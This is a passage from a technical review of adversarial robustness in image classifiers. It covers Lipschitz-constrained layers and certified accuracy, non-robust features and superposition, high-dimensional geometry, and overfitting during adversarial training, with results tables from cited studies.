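| Ordinary, adversarially trained | 95.49 | 91.17 | 88.90 | 86.75 | 84.87 |
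| Parseval, adversarially trained | 96.08 | 92.51 | 90.05 | 86.89 | 84.53 |

Parseval training improved accuracy at every perturbation size, by up to 5 points, and did not reduce clean accuracy. It helped much less than adversarial training against the largest perturbations. The gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 44.62 to 55.41 percent at a perturbation size of 1 percent.

These figures probably overstate the networks' robustness, because the attack takes only one step. The update also keeps the norms only close to 1, and small excesses multiply across layers. If each of 28 layers had a norm of 1.1, the product would be about 14.

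It is also unclear whether the gain came from less error growth. Cisse and colleagues cited a theorem that uses the Lipschitz constant to limit the gap between training and test loss, so Parseval training might also reduce overfitting. Romano, Aberdam and colleagues (2018) offered another explanation in *Adversarial Noise Attacks of Deep Learning Architectures*. They modelled images as combinations of a few filters and proved that classification is more stable when the filters differ more from one another. Parseval training makes the filters more nearly perpendicular, which could make classification more stable.

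### Penalizing the norms during training

Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm regularization leaves most of each matrix alone and penalizes only its largest singular value. It adds the following term to the training loss, where $\sigma(W_l)$ is the operator norm of layer $l$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l \sigma(W_l)^2.$$

The method finds the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a random vector by the matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result, and repeats. If a layer triples the first of two numbers and halves the second, each round multiplies the first by 9 and the second by 0.25 before rescaling. A vector that starts at (1, 1) has a first number 36 times as large as its second after one round and 1,296 times as large after two. The vector soon points almost exactly in the direction that the layer stretches most.

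Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, tested this penalty on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Even when the penalty was strong enough to lower clean accuracy from 93.5 to 81.5 percent, it had almost no effect on how much the network amplified small changes to test images, and accuracy under attack hardly improved. Ten rounds of power iteration per training step worked no better than one.

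This is weaker evidence against growth as the cause than it looks, because the penalty had not reduced growth where it mattered. The product of the norms is a loose bound, so lowering it need not lower the actual growth. Roth and colleagues also pointed out that such a penalty acts on the whole input space, most of which contains no images. Their network also used batch normalization, which rescales activations to a standard spread and can undo the effect of smaller weights.

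### Layers with a norm of one

A stricter approach is to build layers whose norm cannot exceed 1 during training. The simplest way is to divide each weight matrix by its operator norm. However, as *LipSSD* (2026) notes, capping only the largest singular value lets the smaller ones weaken the gradients that training relies on. For example, the division turns singular values of 4 and 1 into 1 and 0.25. If ten layers each scale the same direction by 0.25, a signal in that direction shrinks to about a millionth of its original size.

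Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. They preserve the length of every difference, so the product bound is exact for a stack of them. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe many ways to build them. One starts with an unrestricted square matrix $\theta$ and uses

$$W = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top)$$

as the layer's weights. In two dimensions, $\theta - \theta^\top$ contains a single free number $a$, and $W$ is a rotation by the angle $a$. Training can set $a$ to anything, and the layer will still preserve lengths.

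A Fourier transform turns a convolution into a separate matrix for each frequency, and the same kind of construction works on each of these matrices. BRONet, a convolutional network that Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with reflections, which reverse some directions and leave the rest unchanged.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) dropped convolution in *LipNeXt*. They proved that, when opposite edges of a feature map are treated as joined, a filter acting on that map alone preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the map and may also reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its maps by one position and combines the maps with orthogonal matrices.

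### How the margin gives a guarantee

Suppose a network's list of logits has a Lipschitz constant of $L$. A perturbation $\delta$ then moves the list by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. The worst case for the correct class is that its logit falls by some amount $a$ while a rival's logit rises by $a$. The lead shrinks by $2a$, and the list has moved by $\sqrt{a^2+a^2} = \sqrt{2}\,a$. A movement of a given length can therefore reduce the lead by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that length. If the margin is $M$, the answer can't change as long as

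$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states a version of this guarantee for other norms.

With a margin of 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.35 for a constant of 1 and about 0.00000045 for AlexNet's bound of 790,000. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network, because the margin comes directly from the logits.

Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network of Lipschitz constant 1 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 eliminated it. The constrained network had a margin of only 0.34, but no perturbation smaller than about 0.24 could change its classification. The ResNet's margin was thirty times larger, but it fell at an average rate of about 146 per unit of perturbation, compared with at most 1.41 for the constrained network.

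The guarantee is that small perturbations will not change the network's prediction, but that prediction may be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the network classifies correctly and whose guaranteed radius is large enough.

Software errors can invalidate a certificate. Power iteration approaches the operator norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates the Lipschitz constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed program that certified 98.42 percent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius succeeded.

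### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table shows the results, in percent, that Hu and colleagues reported for BRONet and LipNeXt. The three radii are l2 distances of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some of the networks also trained on images from a generative model.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
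| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 61.6 | 49.1 | 37.7 | 27.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
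| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | No | 41.2 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy is within four points of the 96.3 percent that Roth and colleagues report for an ordinary wide residual network. The gap is much larger on ImageNet, where Inception v3 reached 77.84 percent in 2016, about 21 points more than the largest LipNeXt.

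The certified radii are small compared with the limits used in the usual attacks. A radius of 36/255 lets an attacker change one colour value by 36 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 of a step each. The usual l-infinity limit lets an attacker change every value by up to eight steps, which allows an l2 distance four times the largest radius in the table. The best adversarially trained network in *VanillaBench* still classified 75.28 percent of images correctly under attack at that limit. That figure is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, but no one has proved a robust accuracy close to it for a network with capped layers.

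Limiting each layer's amplification does not prevent overfitting. When LipNeXt was trained without generated images, enlarging it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5 to 85.0 percent but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius from 45.9 to 43.3 percent. Hu and colleagues attributed the fall to overfitting on a small dataset. Amplification was capped in both networks, so overfitting can reduce robustness even when the cap does not increase.

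### Why the guarantee costs clean accuracy

Huster and colleagues suggested in 2018 that networks with capped layers lose accuracy because they cannot represent the functions they need. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value $|x|$ as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, but the weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second each have a norm of $\sqrt{2}$. Dividing each layer by its norm leaves $|x|/2$, so the output changes half as fast as it should.

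The ReLU causes this problem, because a network under the same cap can compute $|x|$ exactly if it instead sorts each pair of activations, putting the larger first. The first layer turns $x$ into $(x/\sqrt{2}, -x/\sqrt{2})$, and sorting gives $(|x|/\sqrt{2}, -|x|/\sqrt{2})$. A second layer with weights $(1/\sqrt{2}, -1/\sqrt{2})$ then outputs $|x|$. Brau and colleagues report proofs that networks with sorting, and residual networks with ReLUs, can approximate any function with a single output and a constant of 1. It is unknown whether this extends to functions with several outputs.

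For two classes, a constant of 1 need not reduce accuracy in principle. Any classifier can be replaced by a score equal to the image's distance from the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This score gives the same answers as the original classifier and can't change faster than the image does. The guaranteed radius equals the true distance to the boundary, so it is as large as possible. Training may still fail to find such a function.

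The competing explanation, associated with Béthune and colleagues' 2022 work, is that the accuracy depends mainly on the loss and the margin it requires. With two classes and a margin of 0.5, the usual loss gives the correct answer a probability of only 62 percent. Training therefore continues to favor wider margins for images that are already classified correctly. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.05 raises the margin to 10 and the probability to more than 99.99 percent, so training can concentrate on the misclassified images. *LiST* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to allowing a Lipschitz constant 20 times larger. Brau and colleagues note that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy.

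Hu and colleagues' ImageNet results support this explanation. Their two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reached 57.0 percent clean accuracy when they trained it for a radius of 36/255 and 41.0 percent when they trained it for a radius of 1. The layers had the same cap both times, so the 16-point difference came from the training settings.

Accuracy also depends on the network's size. On 400 ImageNet classes, making LipNeXt four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5 to 51.7 percent and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 percent. A fixed loss of accuracy from limiting amplification would not explain that improvement. The effect on accuracy also varies with the dataset. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), adding a penalty for a large Lipschitz constant to the training objective lowered a small network's accuracy by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10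 but raised it by 0.12 points on MNIST.

### Adversarial training also limits growth

Adversarial training places no explicit cap on any layer. Roth and colleagues nevertheless proved that, under certain conditions, it is the same as penalizing growth around the training images. Very close to an image $x$, a ReLU network is linear, and a matrix $J(x)$ describes how the logits respond to small changes in the pixels. The penalty is the largest stretch that this matrix can produce:

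$$\text{loss} + \lambda \max_{\|v\|_p = 1} \|J(x)\,v\|_q .$$

Here $p$ is the norm that limits the attack and $q$ the norm that measures the change in the logits. With the l2 norm for both, this is the same kind of local Lipschitz constant that Zou and colleagues measured in AlexNet. The proof covers norms of 1, 2 and infinity, and it requires three conditions:

- The perturbation is too small to switch any ReLU on or off.
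- The attack tries to move the logits as far as possible, rather than to raise the usual classification loss.
- The attack's step size is infinitely large, so each step goes straight to the perturbation limit.

The equivalence holds because PGD behaves like power iteration. Each step runs the network forwards, which multiplies the perturbation by $J$, and then backwards, which multiplies the result by the transpose of $J$. Repeating this turns the perturbation towards the direction that the network stretches most. A single-step attack stops after one round, which helps to explain why training on such attacks protects poorly against stronger ones.

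Real adversarial training meets none of the three conditions, so Roth and colleagues also compared the two methods in practice. They adjusted the penalty so that both methods lost about the same clean accuracy. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Training | Seven-layer network | Wide residual network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial, l2 limit | 83.6 | 91.8 |
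| Penalty on $J(x)$, l2 norm | 84.6 | 91.3 |

The penalized and adversarially trained networks were equally robust to PGD, and both were far more robust than the ordinary ones. Roth and colleagues then computed the singular values of the seven-layer network's response, up to its last hidden layer, around 200 test images and their attacked versions. The penalty and adversarial training had both greatly reduced these values. In all the trained networks, adversarial perturbations pointed mainly along the directions that the network stretched most, which was not true of a network with random weights.

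Roth and colleagues found that the ordinary network's largest singular value rose with distance from an image, while those of the two robust networks stayed low. Both methods made the networks more stable near the data but not everywhere, since they enlarged the regions around real images in which no ReLU switches, but not those around random noise.

This is the best experimental evidence that error growth across layers matters, though it is less independent of adversarial training than it looks. The version of the penalty that worked best compares the logits of a clean image with those of the same image moved in the most sensitive direction. Adversarial training does nearly the same thing, so we should expect similar results.

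In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. They built on an earlier proof that, for certain losses, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on how much the output can change near each image. For very small l-infinity perturbations, this becomes a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. Adversarial training can therefore work by limiting sensitivity even in networks without many layers for an error to grow through.

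### Why a cap is sufficient but not necessary

The margin guarantee holds for every classifier, regardless of its architecture, training data or degree of overfitting. Capping growth is therefore sufficient for robustness if the margins are large enough. Brau and colleagues stress that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have guaranteed radii close to zero if its training ignores the margin.

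A robust classifier can also have a very large Lipschitz constant. For example, a classifier might receive one number and decide by the sign of a score that is −1 for inputs below −0.001, 1 for inputs above 0.001, and linear in between. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000, so a guarantee based on that constant covers only changes smaller than 0.001. But if all real inputs are close to −1 or 1, they are far from the steep part of the score, and an attacker has to change an input by about 1 to change the decision.

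There is some evidence that adversarial training makes networks robust in a different way from Parseval training, which makes every layer preserve distances. Cisse and colleagues compared fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the two methods gave similar robustness to the single-step attack. But capturing 99 percent of the variation in the fourth layer's activations took 0.4 percent of the available dimensions in the adversarially trained network and 56 percent in the Parseval network.

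These experiments support the claim that reducing the whole network's sensitivity near real images, relative to the margin, makes it more robust. They do not establish the common explanation that ordinary networks are vulnerable because errors build up from layer to layer, since the same guarantee would protect a linear classifier with only one layer. They also do not explain why ordinary training makes networks so sensitive to particular small changes.

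## Predictive but fragile features and high-dimensional geometry, from 2018

Ordinary training may make networks sensitive to particular small changes in an image because that sensitivity helps them classify ordinary photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by training networks on images whose labels looked wrong to people. The networks still classified ordinary test images far better than chance. Other researchers have proposed a geometric explanation, that in a space with thousands of dimensions, a point can be very close to an error that almost no random step would reach.

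### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1, and each feature $f$ averages zero. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] > 0.$$

It is robust if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every image:

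$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\, f(x+\delta)\right] > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images but not on attacked ones.

Suppose a classifier has two independent measurements of each image. One is strong but noisy, averaging 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1. The other is a faint pattern that averages 0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Used alone, the strong measurement misclassifies 16 percent of images, while the faint pattern misclassifies about three in ten million.

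If the measurements are normally distributed, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average divided by its variance, which gives the strong measurement a weight of 1 and the faint one a weight of 250. An average dog scores 1 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 26, and an attacker can bring this to zero by lowering the faint pattern by 0.104. A classifier that used only the strong measurement would withstand any change smaller than 1. More training data would not make the accurate classifier safer, because its weights are already the best possible for accuracy.

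Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in problems of this kind, adversarial training makes a classifier act as if the data varied more than they do. If the training in effect added 0.01 to both variances in the example, the weight on the faint pattern would fall from 250 to about 10. The distance from an average dog to the boundary would double to about 0.2, but accuracy would fall from almost 100 to about 97 percent.

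### A training set that makes networks more robust

To look for such features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly the features a robust network uses:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network.
2. For each training image, say a dog, they recorded the activations in the layer just before the class scores.
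3. They took another training image at random, say a ship, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as the dog.
4. They stored the result with the label "dog".

Features that the robust network does not use should stay as they were in the starting image, the ship. Since that image was chosen at random, those features should not help predict the label. For comparison, the researchers built a second set the same way from an ordinary network. The images in this set still looked mostly like their random starting images.

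They then trained new networks on both sets without attacks and tested them on the original test images. The table gives accuracy in percent, with attacks limited by the l2 norm.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Attacked, limit 0.25 | Attacked, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Built from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
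| Built from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.49 to 48.20 percent at the smaller perturbation limit, so vulnerability depends partly on the training data. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, especially at the larger limit.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

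In the experiment that bears most directly on overfitting, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 and gave every training image a new target class. They used PGD, with an l2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, to alter each image slightly so that the network's output moved towards that class. They stored the altered image with the target class as its label, so a person might see a cat labelled "deer". They then trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

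In one version they picked the target class at random, and in the other they used the next class on the list, so cats were labeled "deer" and deer were labeled "dog". The table shows test accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird".

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
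| Altered images, random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, shifted classes | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The shifted version is more surprising because a network that learned from the visible content would call cats "deer" and get almost every test image wrong. To reach 43.7 percent, the network must have learned what the perturbations had in common with real deer.

The patterns in the perturbations helped the second network classify test images that neither network had seen, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting in the narrow sense. If the first network's errors came from chance patterns in its training images, the perturbations would contain those patterns, and a second network that learned them would do no better than guessing on new images.

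The result also fits the observation, first made in 2013, that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on different data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the shifted images. The original ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the kinds that reached higher test accuracy, as one would expect if those kinds pick up the same fragile features.

The experiment does not show that every adversarial example works this way. Like the 2013 transfer test, it also cannot distinguish patterns that hold for deer in general from patterns found only in one dataset.

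### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples without useful features. The method attacks one network while keeping ten others correct. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and target class $t$, it minimizes

$$L(f, x, t) + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y),$$

where $f$ is the network under attack and the $f_i$ are ten ResNet18s trained from different starting weights. A pattern that really indicates deer would push all the networks towards "deer", so the second term discourages it.

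Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. In the table, the attack columns show how often each attack produced the target class, and "new network" means a separately trained ResNet18. The last two columns give the test accuracy of a network trained on the altered images, measured first against the true labels and then against the shifted ones. The shifted labels count "deer" as the right answer for a cat. All figures are percentages.

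| Attack | Attacked network | New network | Accuracy, true labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's examples hardly ever fooled another network, and networks trained on them learned nothing useful about the true classes. Networks therefore have errors specific to their own weights, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", as well as errors that come from shared features. Even networks trained on ordinary PGD examples under the l-infinity limit followed the visible content more often than the perturbation, so the strength of Ilyas and colleagues' effect depends on the attack.

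Nakkiran also built a problem in which overfitting clearly causes adversarial vulnerability. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. After a ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 percent of the labels, pixel changes of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

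In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can come from overfitting. They had claimed only that useful fragile features are one cause, so removing the other causes would not make networks robust. They added that Nakkiran's examples support the link between these features and transfer across networks, since networks also learned nothing useful from the examples that did not transfer.

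### Do the features help other kinds of learning?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides learning from labels. They built robust and non-robust training sets by Ilyas and colleagues' method and trained networks on them using three approaches that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and diffusion models remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal activations to measure how useful those activations were for telling the classes apart.

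Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across all four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, the figures were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples transferred well between different designs of supervised network but poorly between learning methods, even when the networks had the same design.

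Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. In the non-robust set, the label depends on a faint pattern laid over an unrelated picture. A simpler possible explanation is that recording this pattern does little to help a network that learns by filling in missing patches. Either way, the shortcuts work on new test images, so the result does not revive overfitting as the explanation for adversarial vulnerability.

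Their other finding weakens the claim that robustness can come from the data alone. A model trained on one of the robust sets with supervised learning had an accuracy of 14.35 percent under PGD and 12.37 percent under AutoAttack, both at an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Models trained on the robust set with some of the other learning methods had almost no robustness.

### Features that share directions inside a network

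A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if it lets their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. In a layer with two dimensions, for example, three features can point 120 degrees apart. Activating one of them at strength 1 then changes the reading for each of the others by −0.5. In general, if feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

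$$a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_i\cdot v_j).$$

The sum is called interference, and it usually stays small because few features are active in any one image. But an attacker can activate many at once. If fifty features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, activating each at a strength of only 0.2 changes the target's reading by 1.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed in small artificial networks, but expressed hesitation about extending this result to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested whether superposition and vulnerability affect each other, using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer led the networks to pack in more of them, which increased vulnerability. Adversarial training reduced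 both the packing and the vulnerability.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so they could check whether a perturbation had changed the true answer. When the networks had fewer internal dimensions than classes, PGD's perturbations closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features. With one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Compression was therefore enough to cause vulnerability in networks that were more than 95 percent accurate.

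Superposition could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. Strong correlations forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which do not rely on convolution, and placed a narrow layer before the class scores. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes was 0.89 when this layer had two dimensions and only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have far more than ten dimensions at this point, so interference between classes is unlikely to be their main weakness. But strong weight decay reduced the number of dimensions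 that a transformer effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Weight decay, a common remedy for overfitting, may therefore create another source of vulnerability, though a higher correlation does not by itself mean lower robust accuracy.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that the interference builds up as each layer passes unwanted activations to the next, which would give the error-growth explanation a concrete mechanism. They trained a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, to split a ResNet18's activations into individual features, and counted how many were active. PGD raised the count by 12 to 39 percent from the first layer through the third residual stage, and by 179 percent at the fourth. This sudden late jump occurs at about the same place where *A Few Large Shifts* found the largest growth in ResNets on ImageNet. Nobody has yet reduced superposition directly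 in a real network and measured whether robustness improves.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this account with fragile features. In artificial data with 30 strong and 70 weak features, adversarial training made a small network drop exactly the 70 weak ones. The setup made this outcome likely, because the limit on the attacker's perturbations was more than four times the largest value a weak feature could take.

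### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues used high-dimensional spheres to argue that even a model with a small error rate can have an error close to almost every input. This can happen because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any plane through its centre.

On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 0.018 from zero. Suppose a classifier is wrong on the 1 percent of points with the largest first coordinate. Those points have a first coordinate above about 0.042, so a typical point is about that far from an error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a million would only about double the distance to an error, to 0.086. An error region of the same size but any other shape would be at least as close to most points.

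This argument does not depend on how the classifier was trained or how many layers it has. Overfitting would matter only by raising the error rate, and even a large change in the error rate has little effect on the distance.

Photographs, however, are not spread evenly over a sphere. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that geometry cannot be the full explanation, because adversarial training produces classifiers that are reasonably robust on standard datasets within the usual limits on perturbation size.

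### Why random noise misses nearby errors

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that random noise rarely finds these errors, even though they are so close. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. For every image that they could attack successfully, they tried 2,000 random perturbations at each of several sizes. Even perturbations ten times as large as the adversarial one mostly left the answer unchanged. Training with random noise did not make the networks much less vulnerable, and it greatly reduced their accuracy.

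Their model of the effect has two classes, each filling a ball of radius 1, with centres $2\epsilon$ apart. The boundary is the flat surface halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to any flat surface through its centre, so most points are about $\epsilon$ from the boundary. The table shows the results of applying three of Sutton and colleagues' theorems to points spread evenly through the balls, with $\epsilon = 0.05$.

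| Quantity | 3,072 dimensions | 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Points classified correctly | at least 98.9% | at least 99.9998% |
| Points that a chosen change of 0.1 can push across the boundary | at least 98.9% | at least 99.9998% |
| Chance that a random change of up to 0.1 gives a wrong answer | at most 4.2% | at most 0.003% |

The square-root law for linear classifiers applies here too. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of 0.1 typically moves a point only about 0.002 towards the boundary.

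The model involves no overfitting or stacked layers, but it does not explain why the boundary is so close to real photographs. In the model, a change of 0.1 in the right direction also moves a typical point of one class to a typical position in the other, so the new answer may be correct, whereas a photograph of a cat with an adversarial perturbation still looks like a cat.

### How many images a network accepts as a cat

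Salvatore and colleagues proposed in 2026 that boundaries are close because networks accept far too many images as members of each class. For a class $c$, they considered every possible image to which the network gives a probability above 0.9:

$$\left\{x \in [0,1]^{3072} : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\right\}.$$

To sample from this set, they started with an image of uniform random noise, adjusted its pixels to increase the probability of the class, and stopped once it passed 0.9. They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

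$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance in each principal direction. The ratio is 3,072 if the samples vary equally in every direction and 1 if they vary in only one.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary WideResNet and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. An estimate based on the distances between neighbouring samples gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the network's samples looked like noise to people.

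Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy was associated with a lower ratio, down to about 250 in the most robust ones. In a network with 71.07 percent robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140, produced some recognisable images of horses, dogs and deer.

Salvatore and colleagues explain the link with a simplified model in which each class fills an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to 3,072, the expected squared distance between it and a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. The distance is then still about 7, four times the largest l2 change possible under the usual limit of 8/255. Distances in the model therefore shrink, but not to the size of an adversarial perturbation.

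### Whether the starting noise inflates the estimate

The figure of 3,060 depends heavily on the sampler. Uniform noise already has a participation ratio of almost 3,072. In an ordinary network the sampler moves only a very short distance, so the finished samples keep nearly all of the original noise. The ratio would therefore be close to 3,072 even if the network accepted only a small part of the space around each starting point. Starting from photographs and moving equally short distances would probably give a ratio near 10 for the same network.

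The result for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, also suggests that the ratio mainly reflects the starting noise. The ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and essentially the same for a string of random letters.

Calling the ratio a dimension is also inaccurate. If a network gives an image a probability of 0.95, it gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to that one, whichever way the pixels change. The accepted set therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense for any network, robust or not. Networks differ in how the samples spread within the set.

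The finding about distance is more secure. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely correlated with them. Paiton and colleagues also started from real test images. They searched 50 perpendicular directions, and the perturbations that fooled an ordinary network were still hard to see at the fiftieth. Those that fooled an adversarially trained network became noticeable at about the twentieth.

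### Whether the correlation shows a cause

The starting noise cannot explain the differences among the 18 networks, because the sampler began the same way for all of them. But the ratio may largely be another measure of robustness. A robust network's output changes slowly with its input, so the sampler has to move further and overwrites more of the noise, which lowers the ratio. For the networks with the lowest ratios, the squared distance was about 600, more than the 512 expected between two unrelated noise images.

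The threshold of 0.9 is also a problem because robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of only 60 to 70 percent on test images, while ordinary networks often give 95 percent or more. The sampler therefore has to find unusually convincing images for a robust network but not for an ordinary one. Dividing a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 would shrink the accepted set, so the ratio could change while robust accuracy stayed the same.

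Adversarial training could also cause both higher robust accuracy and lower ratios. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce its ratio. A stronger test would train networks to reduce the ratio without adversarial training, keep their confidence comparable, and measure their robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

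## Overfitting during adversarial training, from 2018

Adversarial training makes networks much more robust, but it also makes them overfit on datasets where ordinary training does not. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 can correctly classify nearly all of its training images under attack and still fail on about half of the attacked test images. Stopping training early and adding data both help. Even when they overfit badly, adversarially trained networks are far more robust than ordinary ones.

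### The min-max objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimization with a maximization inside it:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

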